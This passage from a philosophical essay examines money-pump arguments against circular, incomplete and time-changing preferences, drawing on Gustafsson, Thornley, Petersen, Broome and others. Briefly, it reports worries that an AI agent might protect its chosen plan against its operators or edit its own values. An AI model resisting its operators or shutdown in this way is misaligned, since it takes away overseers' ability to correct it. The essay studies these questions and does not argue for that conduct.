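A similar step has caused trouble in the Dutch book argument about beliefs. Some defenders of that argument begin with an agent who has to announce odds and let an opponent choose which side to bet on. They argue that inconsistent odds are irrational for this agent, and then extend the verdict to everyone. Suppose the agent must announce odds on a mathematical claim that she knows to be either provable or refutable, but she has no idea which. If she announces one half, an opponent who picks the right side is certain to win. If she guesses 0 or 1, she at least has a chance of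 losing nothing. Yet when she doesn't have to bet, one half is the sensible opinion. Gustafsson can answer this objection because he excludes exploiters who know more than their victims, and an opponent could be sure of picking the right side only by knowing more mathematics than the agent.

The premise makes the chance of ever meeting such a dean irrelevant, which is harder to accept for someone who, like the second speaker, began from the danger of being exploited. That chance matters a great deal to an agent that wants to protect its resources. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever losing $60 to a scheming dean, its circular preferences cost it 0.6 cents on average, and it should not spend even a cent on removing them. A reader who adopts Gustafsson's argument can ignore this calculation, but then can't give an agent that cares about its resources and not about being rational any reason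 to change. The second speaker needs to choose between arguing from danger and arguing from irrationality, because the loss is certain only in an imagined meeting, while the danger depends on the chance of a real one.

### What follows from a contradiction, and from a conflict

In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, a property logicians call explosion. Suppose someone believes that the shop is open and also that it is not. From the first belief, it follows that either the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. From the second belief, that the shop is not open, it then follows that the moon is made of cheese. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, mentions explosion alongside a simpler problem, which is that contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so anyone who has them is wrong about something.

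Conflicting desires have neither problem. The man who wanted to help his friend move house and to look after his sick father could not do both, but no third desire follows from those two, and neither of them is false. Johnston says that desires cannot be inconsistent "in any straightforward sense", although she notes that philosophers usually assume that having conflicting ends is bad.

Bernard Williams emphasized this contrast in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). A man who discovers that two of his beliefs conflict learns that at least one is false, but discovering that he can't satisfy two desires doesn't count against either of them. He may act on one and still regret not satisfying the other. Williams thought that moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire in this respect. A son who goes to his father instead of keeping a promise to a friend still owes the friend an apology, and we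 would think less of him if he decided that the promise had never mattered.

Beliefs, too, affect more than a person's choices. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) explains Christensen's view with the example of someone who is confident that her partner loves her. She would bet on it, but she would also feel joy, plan to spend more time with him and expect them to be together in five years. None of these obviously does more than the others to make her state of mind a belief. The same seems true of values. The son's care for his friend shows in his apology and his regret, even though it did not decide what he did on Saturday. An agent's ranking of its options may therefore be faulty even when the values behind it are not, as with the tenant, whose circular ranking came from a rule for counting advantages.

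Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that rules can be consistent even if they sometimes clash. In her view, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them. She imagined a card game in which two players each turn up a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, each has won under one of the rules. Marcus still considered the rules consistent, because after a lucky shuffle the players could get through the whole pack without a clash.

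Marcus's test resembles the usual one for beliefs, which are consistent if there is some possible situation in which they are all true. She counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible situation in which they don't clash. Under Gustafsson's premise, by contrast, a set of preferences is faulty if even one possible situation forces irrationality. Suppose we treat the candidate's preferences as three rules about which contract to take from each pair. She could obey all three if she only ever had to choose from one pair at a time. Circular preferences can therefore pass the test that most resembles logical consistency, so if something is wrong with them, it is something other than a contradiction.

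The second speaker could reply that preferring A to B is judging that A is better. John Broome, among others, holds that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, as "taller than" is. On that view, the candidate believes three things that cannot all be true, so she has contradicted herself in the ordinary way. The reply is persuasive if there are facts about which contract is better and her preferences are opinions about those facts. But an anti-realist can say that she ranks the contracts without claiming that any of them is better, so she has not contradicted herself.

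Even if exploitable values were faulty in the way contradictory beliefs are, making them consistent might not be urgent. Johnston argues that inconsistent beliefs are sometimes rational, because forcing all of one's beliefs to be consistent can be worse than working with inconsistent ones. People think of a table as solid and also as mostly empty space, and a scientist may need both ideas. Someone who has just given up smoking for the fourth time has evidence from past attempts that this one will fail, but their resolution to stop gives them a different kind of reason to believe it will succeed. People in these situations do not go on to infer arbitrary claims from the contradiction. Johnston also thinks that some inconsistencies are not worth the effort of removing. Her example is a person who picks up conflicting ideas about welding from a lecture and will never think about welding again.

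### When two outcomes count as one

To find an inconsistency in an agent's choices, we have to know when it faces the same option twice. Amartya Sen made this point in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. He seems inconsistent, because he chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, until we learn that he does not want to take the last one. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. He added that choices are not statements, so they cannot contradict each other as "it is raining" and "it is not raining" do.

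We could describe the guest's options more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different outcomes. His choices would then be consistent. But the same method can make any conduct consistent. If the candidate treated "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" as different outcomes, and did the same for the other contracts, her preferences would no longer form a circle.

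Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Cowardice is something a person can reasonably care about, so staying at home instead of climbing is a different outcome from staying at home instead of seeing Rome. The candidate needs a reason of that sort. If the only difference she can give is that the other contract was B in one case and C in the other, her preferences are still circular.

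Gustafsson adopts a similar principle, that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. He uses it to close a loophole in Maurice's case. Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. His preferences are then circular again, but it seems that no trader could test them, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may reasonably care about the cowardice but not about the list of alternatives, so the outcome to consider is staying at home without being a coward. A trader could offer him a choice between that and mountaineering, for example when a storm warning makes staying at home prudent, so the money pump is possible again.

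The principle seems to have trouble with differences too small to notice. A coffee drinker may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but still taste the difference between one and three. If she has to be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, the principle makes one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but not one the same as three. Gustafsson answers that she can tell the one-lump cup from the two-lump cup indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup.

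The candidate might also say that she cares, for its own sake, about not being pumped. In the dean's original scheme, she would then rather keep B than pay $20 for a contract she could have kept for free. Gustafsson thinks this preference is irrational, because by that point the free contract is a sunk cost. That answer does not immediately work for the upfront pump, where she still has A when the dean first asks for money and could keep it by refusing every offer. But he points out that once she has refused to pay, the remaining offers no longer threaten to pump her, so she will follow her ordinary preferences and take B. Since she can foresee this, Gustafsson concludes that she should already regard A as lost.

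Many people would disagree with Gustafsson about what they may care about. They would rather drop $20 in the street than hand it to a man who is making fools of them, because they think being made a fool of is bad in itself. Gustafsson has to call this irrational when it leads them to refuse the dean, and he accepts that restricting what a rational agent may prefer departs from a purely formal decision theory. This weakens the comparison with logic, because nobody can check preferences for cycles without first deciding which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, whereas a logician can check whether an argument is valid without knowing what it is about.

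Broome concluded that anyone who puts no limits on what it is rational to want cannot usefully demand that preferences be transitive, because the demand would rule nothing out. The second speaker's being, which can choose its values freely, might use this to deny that it has any inconsistency to remove, but it would have to care about the differences it named between options. If the candidate says that paying for A is worse when she could have had it for free, and then pays the dean anyway, the difference does not matter enough to her to break the cycle in her preferences.

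## Values that cannot be ranked against each other

The nurse who cannot choose between a hospital post in her home town and a research post abroad would be glad of either, and an extra £500 a year for one of them does not decide it for her. Her preferences are not circular, so a trader cannot lead her round in a circle as the dean led the candidate, but he might still profit from her inability to rank the two posts.

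Gustafsson gives the example of a shopper with a preferential gap between his apple and an orange. A $1 charge on the apple does not make him prefer the orange, whereas it would if he were indifferent between the two. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) contrasts choosing between two pots of ten $1 bills with choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An eleventh bill in one pot settles which pot to take, but adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice between the egg and the album.

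We can't tell a gap from indifference by watching the shopper choose between the two fruits. In either case, he may toss a coin, or take the apple one day and the orange the next. Thornley argues that a person can choose arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them, so the fact that everyone has to choose something doesn't show that everyone has complete preferences.

The small charge also lets a trader exploit the agent. Gustafsson points out that an agent that satisfied expected utility theory would be no easier to exploit if we merely relabelled its indifferences as gaps. He also distinguishes a gap from a comparison that the agent has never made. On his account, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A shopper who has never thought about quinces and medlars therefore has no gap between them if he would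 rank them on comparing them.

Having several values does not by itself create gaps. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) defines incommensurability, its term for a gap, as a relation among options, not objectives. Someone who likes apples and oranges may prefer a bag of three apples and four oranges to a bag of five apples and two oranges, and still have a gap between the first bag and a bag of one apple and seven oranges. The nurse, likewise, would take the research post without hesitation if it offered her more interesting work, better pay and a shorter journey to her family. Her values leave only some pairs of jobs unranked, and a trader has to find one of those pairs.

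### A scheme that no trader can count on

The simplest scheme against a preferential gap has two steps. Thornley credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997. A stallholder offers the shopper an orange for his apple. If the shopper accepts, the stallholder offers him the apple back for the orange and $1. The shopper has no preference against either exchange, but if he makes both, he leaves with the apple he brought and $1 less. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. A "souring" is a version of an option that is slightly worse but otherwise the same.

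But nothing requires the shopper to go along with the scheme. He could keep the apple at the start, or take the orange and stop. In the dean's upfront scheme, the candidate's preferences required her to pay. Gustafsson calls a scheme "forcing" if the agent is rationally required to go along with it at every step, and he thinks schemes without this feature are implausible ways to exploit anyone. If the shopper stops after taking the orange, the stallholder has only swapped an orange for an apple, which the stallholder may not have wanted to do.

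The scheme can still cost the shopper money if he settles every unranked choice at random. Suppose he tosses a fair coin at each offer. Half the time he keeps the apple, a quarter of the time he finishes with the orange, and a quarter of the time he pays the dollar. A stallholder who has plenty of both fruits and does not care which he gives away makes an average of 25 cents per round, or about $25 over a hundred rounds, though he cannot count on a profit in any one round.

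The shopper could protect himself by making only exchanges he strictly prefers. He would then refuse the orange and keep his apple. But this caution can cost him money. Suppose the stallholder offers an orange for the apple, and will then give back the apple and a dollar for the orange. If the shopper refuses the first exchange, he keeps only the apple when he could have had the apple and a dollar. A good policy should avoid the loss in the first scheme without missing the gain in the second.

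### Refusing what is worse than a rejected option

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. When the shopper trades his apple for the orange, he turns down a free apple. The second trade would give him an apple for $1, which is worse than a free apple, so he refuses and keeps the orange. He could also keep the apple at the start, and he doesn't have to decide which fruit he prefers.

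The candidate with circular preferences could have kept her money by following a similar rule, but it would sometimes have made her refuse a contract that she preferred to the one she had. The shopper, by contrast, doesn't prefer the apple with the charge to the orange, so he can refuse that apple without going against any of his preferences.

Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it uses backward induction. Suppose an agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. It ranks B below A, so the policy forbids B and leaves it with C. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, it also ranks C below A. Both B and C were therefore worse than A, and an agent that knew the offers and used backward induction would have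 taken A.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what it will be offered. Suppose the shopper trades his apple for an orange and unexpectedly finds that the orange is mouldy. The stallholder will take it back and return the apple for $1. The shopper would rather pay for the apple than keep the mouldy orange, but the policy forbids him to pay for an apple after turning down a free one, so following it means acting against his preference. Thornley, like Rabinowicz, holds that losses caused by ignorance of the offers do not count against an agent's preferences. But an agent that wants to protect its resources when it may face surprises needs a less strict policy.

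If this policy works, it undermines completeness, which Gustafsson uses as a premise in his money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. Without that premise, he has no complete argument that a rational agent must satisfy expected utility theory. His argument against circular preferences does not rely on completeness, so it survives, and the shopper's policy does not help the candidate.

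Thornley argues that no theorem shows that advanced artificial agents will either behave as expected utility maximizers or pursue strategies worse than others open to them, though discussions of AI safety often claim that certain theorems do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences an expected-utility scale can represent, not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are about exploitation, but they rest on substantive premises that an opponent can reject.

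### What Petersen proves

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with gaps in their preferences end up pursuing plans that they rank below other available plans. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) answers them with a formal rule of choice and theorems about it. Under this rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates any available plan that it ranks below another, and any plan it considers equal to an eliminated one. If several plans remain, it avoids those that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

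The past therefore matters only when present preferences don't settle the choice. In the case of the mouldy orange, the shopper's present preferences favour paying for the apple, so he can take it.

Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy strong acyclicity. This condition forbids any cycle in which the agent ranks each option at least as high as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. It does not require preferences to be complete or even transitive. Gustafsson defends the same condition with a money-pump argument that does not assume completeness. If someone accepts that argument but rejects Gustafsson's argument for completeness, the preferences they allow are exactly those that Petersen's theorems cover.

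The theorems concern two kinds of protection. An agent is "unexploitable" in Petersen's sense if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is "opportunistic" if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to. The shopper with his coin is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because he loses money to the stallholder even though his preferences never require him to hand it over.

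Petersen establishes the following:

- If the agent knows for certain what its choices lead to, strong acyclicity alone protects it from forced losses, even if it never looks ahead.
- With the tie-breaking rule, an agent that chooses a plan afresh at each step is also opportunistic under certainty. The result extends to uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
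- An agent that combines the rule with backward induction gets the same protection without that restriction on probabilities. Backward induction without the tie-breaker is not enough.

An agent following the rule would trade the apple for the orange, then either keep the orange or trade it for an apple and a dollar, since it ranks neither of those below anything else on offer. It would not keep the original apple, because it could have an apple and a dollar instead.

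Petersen's results show what happens to an agent that uses the rule. They do not show that a rational agent must break ties this way.

Petersen argues that an agent with this rule hasn't acquired complete preferences, even if it later acts as though it has. After the shopper has given up his apple and refused to pay for its return, he behaves exactly like a man who prefers oranges. But Petersen looks at which plans were acceptable at the start. The shopper could equally well have kept the apple, so taking the orange doesn't show that his preferences required it. Petersen compares him to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily.

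The reply is less straightforward when the agent meets choices it had not imagined. Petersen proves, for cases without chance events, that if these choices bring no new options, the rule leaves open every choice that was open before. New options can settle some choices. But if the agent's preferences are transitive, the choice between options it cannot rank against each other stays open, provided it ranks none of them below anything else.

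A further theorem applies when options fall into groups, where each option is comparable to every other option in its group and to none outside it. The agent's choice then stays arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups. Most gaps in human preferences do not fit this pattern. The nurse cannot rank the hospital post against the research post, but she could if the hospital added £50,000 a year. The better-paid hospital post is comparable to both original posts, which are not comparable to each other, so the options cannot be divided into such groups. The theorem about options that the agent cannot rank against each other may still apply to her, because it does not require these groups.

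A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the agent acts as though its preferences were complete from the first step onwards, so the rule only moves the change to the beginning. This mattered to the commenter because Petersen was defending Thornley's proposal for AI systems that willingly shut down, which relies on preferential gaps, and an agent that has picked a plan might protect it against its operators. The shopper keeps his money whether or not the commenter is right. A later section discusses whether an agent with gaps would go further and edit its preferences to complete them.

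### A scheme that exploits caution

Gustafsson agrees that the stallholder's two-step scheme does not show that a preferential gap is irrational. But he thinks a rational shopper would avoid the scheme by refusing the first exchange, and he bases a second scheme on that refusal.

Gustafsson begins from the claim that it is irrational to make both exchanges and pay $1 for an apple one could have kept. Since the shopper's beliefs and preferences are assumed to be in order, one of the exchanges must have been a mistake. The second was not, because the free apple was already gone and the shopper had no preference between keeping the orange and paying $1 for an apple. The mistake must have been the first exchange, in which the shopper gave up something he preferred to what he finally got. Gustafsson also holds that whether the first exchange was a mistake cannot depend on what the shopper does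 afterwards. He concludes that taking the orange is irrational even for a shopper who then keeps it.

Gustafsson considers and rejects an argument that the second exchange is the mistake instead. At the second offer, the shopper might reason that he was rational to give up the apple, and that this can be true only if he now keeps the orange. Gustafsson sees no reason for the shopper to care at that point whether his earlier choice was rational.

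In its general form, the resulting principle of precaution forbids refusing an offer if refusing might rationally lead to something worse than accepting and could not rationally lead to anything the agent prefers to accepting. A shopper who follows it is safe from the two-step scheme, because giving up the free apple might lead to paying $1 for an apple and cannot lead to anything he prefers to the free one.

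The Precaution Money Pump exploits a shopper who follows this principle. We can set it up with up to four offers, ending the meeting as soon as he accepts one. If he refuses them all, he keeps his apple without paying. We have to assume that he still can't rank the fruits against each other when the apple comes with a $2 charge or the orange with a $1 charge.

| Offer | Result if he accepts | Possible results if he refuses | What precaution requires |
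|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to keep the apple | apple, $1 paid | apple with $2 paid, or orange | accept |
| Pay $2 to keep the apple | apple, $2 paid | orange | either |
| Exchange the apple for an orange | orange | orange with $1 paid, or apple | accept |
| Exchange the apple for an orange and pay $1 | orange, $1 paid | apple | either |

We start again from the bottom row, the last offer, where the shopper has no preference between an apple and an orange that costs him $1. He might rationally choose either. One step earlier, he can have an orange for free. If he refuses, he will end up either with an orange that costs him $1, which is worse, or with an apple, which he does not prefer to the free orange. So as a precaution, he should take the free orange.

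He knows this when he considers paying $2 to keep the apple. If he refuses, he gets an orange, and since he has no preference between the two outcomes, he might rationally accept or refuse. So if he refuses the opening offer, he might end up paying $2 for the apple, which is worse than paying $1, and he cannot end up with anything he prefers to keeping the apple for $1. Precaution therefore requires him to pay the dollar. He has then paid for an apple he already had, and unlike in the two-step scheme, he had no other choice that Gustafsson would count as rational.

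The argument against circular preferences assumed that past options do not bear on present choice, and this argument needs that premise too. To reach the principle of precaution and build the scheme, Gustafsson adds several others:

- If a gap survives some small worsening of one option, it also survives some small worsening of the other.
- Making both exchanges in the two-step scheme is irrational.
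- If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact goes on to do.

He supports the first of these by saying that an agent with a gap must be perplexed about the comparison, and that the perplexity should apply in both directions. The premise is plausible when the options are fruit. He can also extend the scheme backwards to take a large sum, as with circular preferences, but only if the gap remains when the sums on both sides are large.

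Suppose the shopper follows Thornley's policy instead. He refuses to pay $1 for the apple. Paying $2 for it would be worse than an option he has turned down, so he refuses that too. He can then take the orange for free. If he refuses it, he must also refuse an orange for $1, and he keeps the apple. He ends up with one of the fruits and all his money, and has never gone against a preference.

### Whether a rejected option may still count

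Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows the plan it has adopted unless it prefers not to. He agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required this policy, but he denies that it does. The shopper at the last of the four offers, for example, had planned not to pay for an orange because he could have had one for free. That reason no longer applies, because the free orange is no longer available, and he does not prefer the apple to the orange with the charge. Paying would make his refusal of the free orange look foolish, but Gustafsson thinks this does not affect whether paying now is rational.

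This objection is milder than the one Gustafsson makes to the resolute candidate, whose refusal of a contract she preferred he called irrational. He says that it would not be irrational for the shopper to accept the orange with the charge, but he does not say that refusing it would be irrational. He also notes that refusing it to follow a plan does not by itself conflict with the premise about past options. The conflict arises only if we say that rationality requires the shopper to refuse.

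The shopper can therefore make a habit of refusing and be certain that he will keep to it. He then seems to have no reason to pay a dollar at the opening offer to avoid a choice he knows he will not make. Gustafsson anticipates this objection. He replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the agent believes, so it applies even to an agent that is certain how it will break ties.

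That reply seems to count against the principle as much as for it. A dieter who is certain she won't order dessert has no reason to pay extra for a restaurant that doesn't serve any. Ordering dessert may not be irrational, but that gives her no reason to guard against it if she knows she won't. If she did order it, we could say she had surprised herself without saying she had been wrong to walk in. Anyone who says this about the shopper has to give up one of Gustafsson's other premises, most likely the claim that making both exchanges must be irrational even when the agent was certain it would make only one.

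The dispute is mainly about whether past options may bear on present choice. If they may, a free orange that the shopper has refused can make it irrational to pay for one later, and he can rely on his own rationality to protect him. If past options may not count, Gustafsson's argument still depends on the claim that the shopper must guard against permissible choices he knows he won't make. A reader who accepts both claims can conclude that gaps are irrational, but neither claim gives the shopper a practical reason to remove his gap, because he loses money only if he fails to keep a habit that makes him no worse off by his own values.

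Some critics reject the premise about past options. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* calls it wrong because an agent can succeed in some decision problems only by taking account of branches it can no longer reach. AI alignment researchers call this way of choosing "updatelessness", and Petersen regards it as an informal version of resolute choice. The shopper needs only a much weaker view. He considers past options only when his preferences don't settle the choice, so he never has to refuse something he prefers for the sake of an earlier option. The essay tries not to rely on incomplete preferences to make its case.

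Philosophers often use the small-improvement test to argue that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) show that this is one of three arguments with the same conclusion, and they work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They find that these arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and suggest that the arguments reveal one only if the preferences are in fact complete.

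Suppose the shopper's preferences are complete. Since he prefers neither fruit, he must be indifferent between the apple and the orange, and likewise between the orange and the apple with a $1 charge. Transitivity then requires him to be indifferent between the apple with the charge and the apple without it, but he prefers not to pay. Complete preferences would therefore violate transitivity, which the gap in his preferences lets him avoid. Gustafsson observes that an indifference that ignored small charges would also be open to a version of the Precaution Money Pump, so calling the gap "indifference" would not protect the shopper from Gustafsson's argument.

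### Choosing before the conflict is settled

The shopper's policy determines what he refuses, but not which fruit he takes first. Philosophers who write about conflicting values have mostly studied this kind of choice. Isaac Levi argued that people often have to act before they have decided how to weigh their values, and that they may then choose any option that is best on at least one of the weightings they still take seriously. The nurse might take the hospital post because it is best if home matters most, or the research post because it is best if the work matters most. She could not take a third job that was worse than one of those two on every weighting.

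Joseph Raz thought that reasons often make several options eligible without ranking them, and that the person's will then settles the choice. Chang holds that two such options can still be comparable by being "on a par", which is distinct from one being better or both being equally good. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), an earlier paper by Gustafsson, describes two standard readings of a case in which someone is choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. She may lack a ranking of the two careers, or it may be indeterminate how she ranks them.

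These accounts disagree about what, if anything, is missing when a choice survives the test with a small improvement, but they can agree about what the nurse should do once she has chosen. Suppose she takes the research post, and a year later the hospital offers her the old job again at £500 a year less than before. If her values are the same, she stays where she is under Thornley's policy, and she has no preference against staying. But suppose she has come to care more about being near her family during the year. She now prefers the hospital post even at the lower salary, and following the policy would mean acting against that preference. Under Petersen's rule she could go home, but she would then have £500 a year less than if she had taken the hospital's first offer. The guarantee against such losses no longer covers her, because Petersen's theorems assume that the agent's preferences stay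 the same from one choice to the next.

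## Values that change between one trade and the next

The nurse could have lost her £500 a year even without a preferential gap, because the loss came from a change in what she cared about. An agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory on Monday and again on Friday, and still lose money if its values change in between.

In the money pumps described so far, the agent's preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last. Now suppose an agent values a painting at $100, and a dealer sells it the painting for $90. The agent then edits its values so that the painting is worth only $20 to it, and the dealer buys the painting back for $30. Each deal leaves the agent $10 better off by the values it has at the time, but after both it has no painting and $60 less than it started with.

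| Outcome | Worth to the agent before the edit | Worth to the agent after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No deals | $0 | $0 |
| Buy the painting and keep it | +$10 | −$70 |
| Buy the painting and sell it back | −$60 | −$60 |

People do something similar when they sell an exercise bike for a third of what they paid, and we don't usually call them irrational. But they may have got some use out of the bike, whereas this agent edits its values as soon as it gets the painting home. Both before and after the edit, it would rather make neither deal than both. The candidate also never preferred losing $60 to keeping her money, but her preferences were circular, and this agent's never are.

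### Refusing the deal, blocking the edit or paying to be bound

If the agent knows that the edit is coming and cannot stop it, it can avoid the loss by planning ahead. It predicts that it will sell the painting for $30, so it expects to lose $60 if it accepts the dealer's first offer, and it refuses.

If the agent controls the edit, it can buy the painting and leave its values alone. If it edited them after buying, it would then sell the painting for $30. By its present values the painting is worth $100, so it would lose $70 and would want at least that much to make the edit. A dealer who paid it $70, and then $30 for the painting, would have spent $100 to recover something he had sold for $90. He cannot make money this way from an agent that looks ahead and controls its own edits.

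The agent could also buy the painting, let the edit happen and arrange to be unable to sell. The purchase is worth $10 by its present values, so it would pay up to $10 for such an arrangement. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), one of the works that describe how outsiders can profit from predictable changes in preference, suggests leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment or being tied to the mast like Ulysses. It adds that an agent might simply decide it would prefer to be consistent and make the effort to become so.

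Binding makes sense only if the agent still wants the result on the supposition that its values will have changed. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives one example that fails this test and one that passes. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, and if he wants it only for the thrill, he has no reason to make his older self go. Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to effective charities, although he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The charities will do as much good whether or not he still cares about them, so the commitment serves his present values, though his older self may resent having had the money spent for him.

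Some preferences reverse predictably without any editing. According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Someone with these preferences who is due $100 in 30 days might pay a dollar to exchange it for the later $110, then pay another dollar a month later to change back. The paper treats the problem facing someone who knows her preferences will reverse as a game. It also shows that an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent over time will have little to regret. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that an artificial agent with this problem might edit its preferences to remove it, but that it might also be unable or unwilling to do so and try to constrain its future self instead.

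### When looking ahead does not help

Foresight saved the agent from the dealer because buying the painting was a bad choice if the agent was going to sell it later. In other cases the first step looks good whatever happens later. Hedden borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at twenty and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a binding contract now to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he does both, the donations cancel out.

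| Donations | Young man's ranking | Old man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | 1st | 4th |
| Neither | 2nd | 2nd |
| Both | 3rd | 3rd |
| Right only | 4th | 1st |

The young man does better by signing whether or not the old man donates, and the old man does better by donating whether or not the young man signed. Together they give away the whole inheritance for nothing, an outcome both rank below keeping it. The young man can foresee this and still signs, because refusing would leave the right-wing donation unopposed.

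If the young man could bind his later self, he would sign the contract and forbid the second donation. That avoids the waste, but gives the old man the result he likes least. A bargain in which neither donates would be fairer. The young man prefers no donations to two, so he would accept if he trusted the old man to keep to it. But at sixty the old man would rather donate, and his younger self can no longer retaliate. He would keep the bargain only if he were resolute, and he would be doing it for a younger self whose politics he now detests.

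Dougherty found a similar trap for people who merely prefer their pain to be in the past, and Hedden retells it. A coin toss has decided whether a patient will have four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or three hours on Thursday alone. She doesn't know the result, and a drug on Wednesday will make her forget whether she had surgery on Tuesday. She is also risk-averse, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the best and worst cases.

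On Monday she can take a pill that shortens Thursday's surgery by 29 minutes if she is on the first course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the second. The first course has five hours of pain ahead and the second has three, so the pill narrows the difference, and she takes it. By Wednesday, Tuesday's pain no longer matters to her, and the second course is worse because it has three hours of pain left and the first has one. A new pill would lengthen Thursday's surgery by 30 minutes on the first course and shorten it by 30 minutes on the second, so she takes that too. Together the pills add one minute of pain on either course. She has not edited her values, and in the ordinary sense they have not changed.

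### Beliefs that change between one bet and the next

A bookmaker can exploit changing beliefs much as the dealer exploited changing values. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, in which the agent makes its bets at different times. David Lewis and Paul Teller used one to defend conditionalization, the rule that when an agent learns something, its new probability for any claim should equal the probability it previously gave that claim supposing that what it has now learned was true.

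Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the barometer will fall overnight, and a 60% chance of rain if it does. But if the agent actually sees the barometer fall, it will become 80% sure of rain. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three bets that seem fair to the agent when it makes them:

- Tonight, he buys from the agent, for 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. They cancel the deal if the barometer does not fall.
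- Also tonight, he bets the agent 10p at even odds that the barometer will not fall.
- Tomorrow, if the barometer has fallen, he sells the ticket back to the agent for 80p.

If the barometer falls, the bookmaker makes 20p on the ticket and loses 10p on the side bet. If it doesn't, he wins 10p on the side bet and makes nothing on the ticket. The agent loses 10p either way. In general, if the agent gives the evidence a probability of *d*, gives rain a probability of *n* conditional on that evidence, and would move to *r* on learning it, the bookmaker's guaranteed profit is *d* × (*r* − *n*) pounds for each £1 ticket. If *r* is below *n*, he takes the other side of every bet.

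In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used a Dutch book of the same design to defend a principle he called Reflection, which requires an agent to treat its later self as an expert. If the agent supposes that it will later give a claim a probability of *r*, it should, on that supposition, give the claim a probability of *r* now. The woman who expects to take the drug that makes people think they can fly breaks this principle, and we would think less of her judgment if she obeyed it. Even ordinary forgetting breaks it. In William Talbott's example, a diner eating spaghetti knows she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. She would pay 99p now for a ticket that pays £1 if tonight's dinner is spaghetti, and would later sell it for 10p, losing 89p. She should not respond by doubting what is on her plate. Miller (2022) discusses a similar case about breakfast in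 *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* and says that we are all exposed to such losses.

The argument for conditionalization is more persuasive than the one for Reflection, but it is harder to apply to values. The agent with the barometer already had a view of how the reading bore on rain, and its new opinion went against that view. The agent that edits the painting's value from $100 to $20 has learned nothing about the painting. If it had learned that the painting was a forgery, conditionalization would apply to the change in its beliefs. There is no comparable rule for how an agent's values should respond to evidence, so the edit cannot violate one.

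### The couple and the joint account

Christensen replied to van Fraassen in 1991 that two people who disagree can be made to lose money in the same way. Suppose a husband thinks there is a 40% chance of rain and his wife thinks there is a 70% chance. A bookmaker buys a £1 rain ticket from him for 40p and sells her one for 70p. The bookmaker makes 30p whether or not it rains, and if the couple share a bank account, it loses 30p. Yet we would not conclude that either of them was irrational, or that married people must agree about the weather. Christensen thought the same was true of one person's beliefs at different times.

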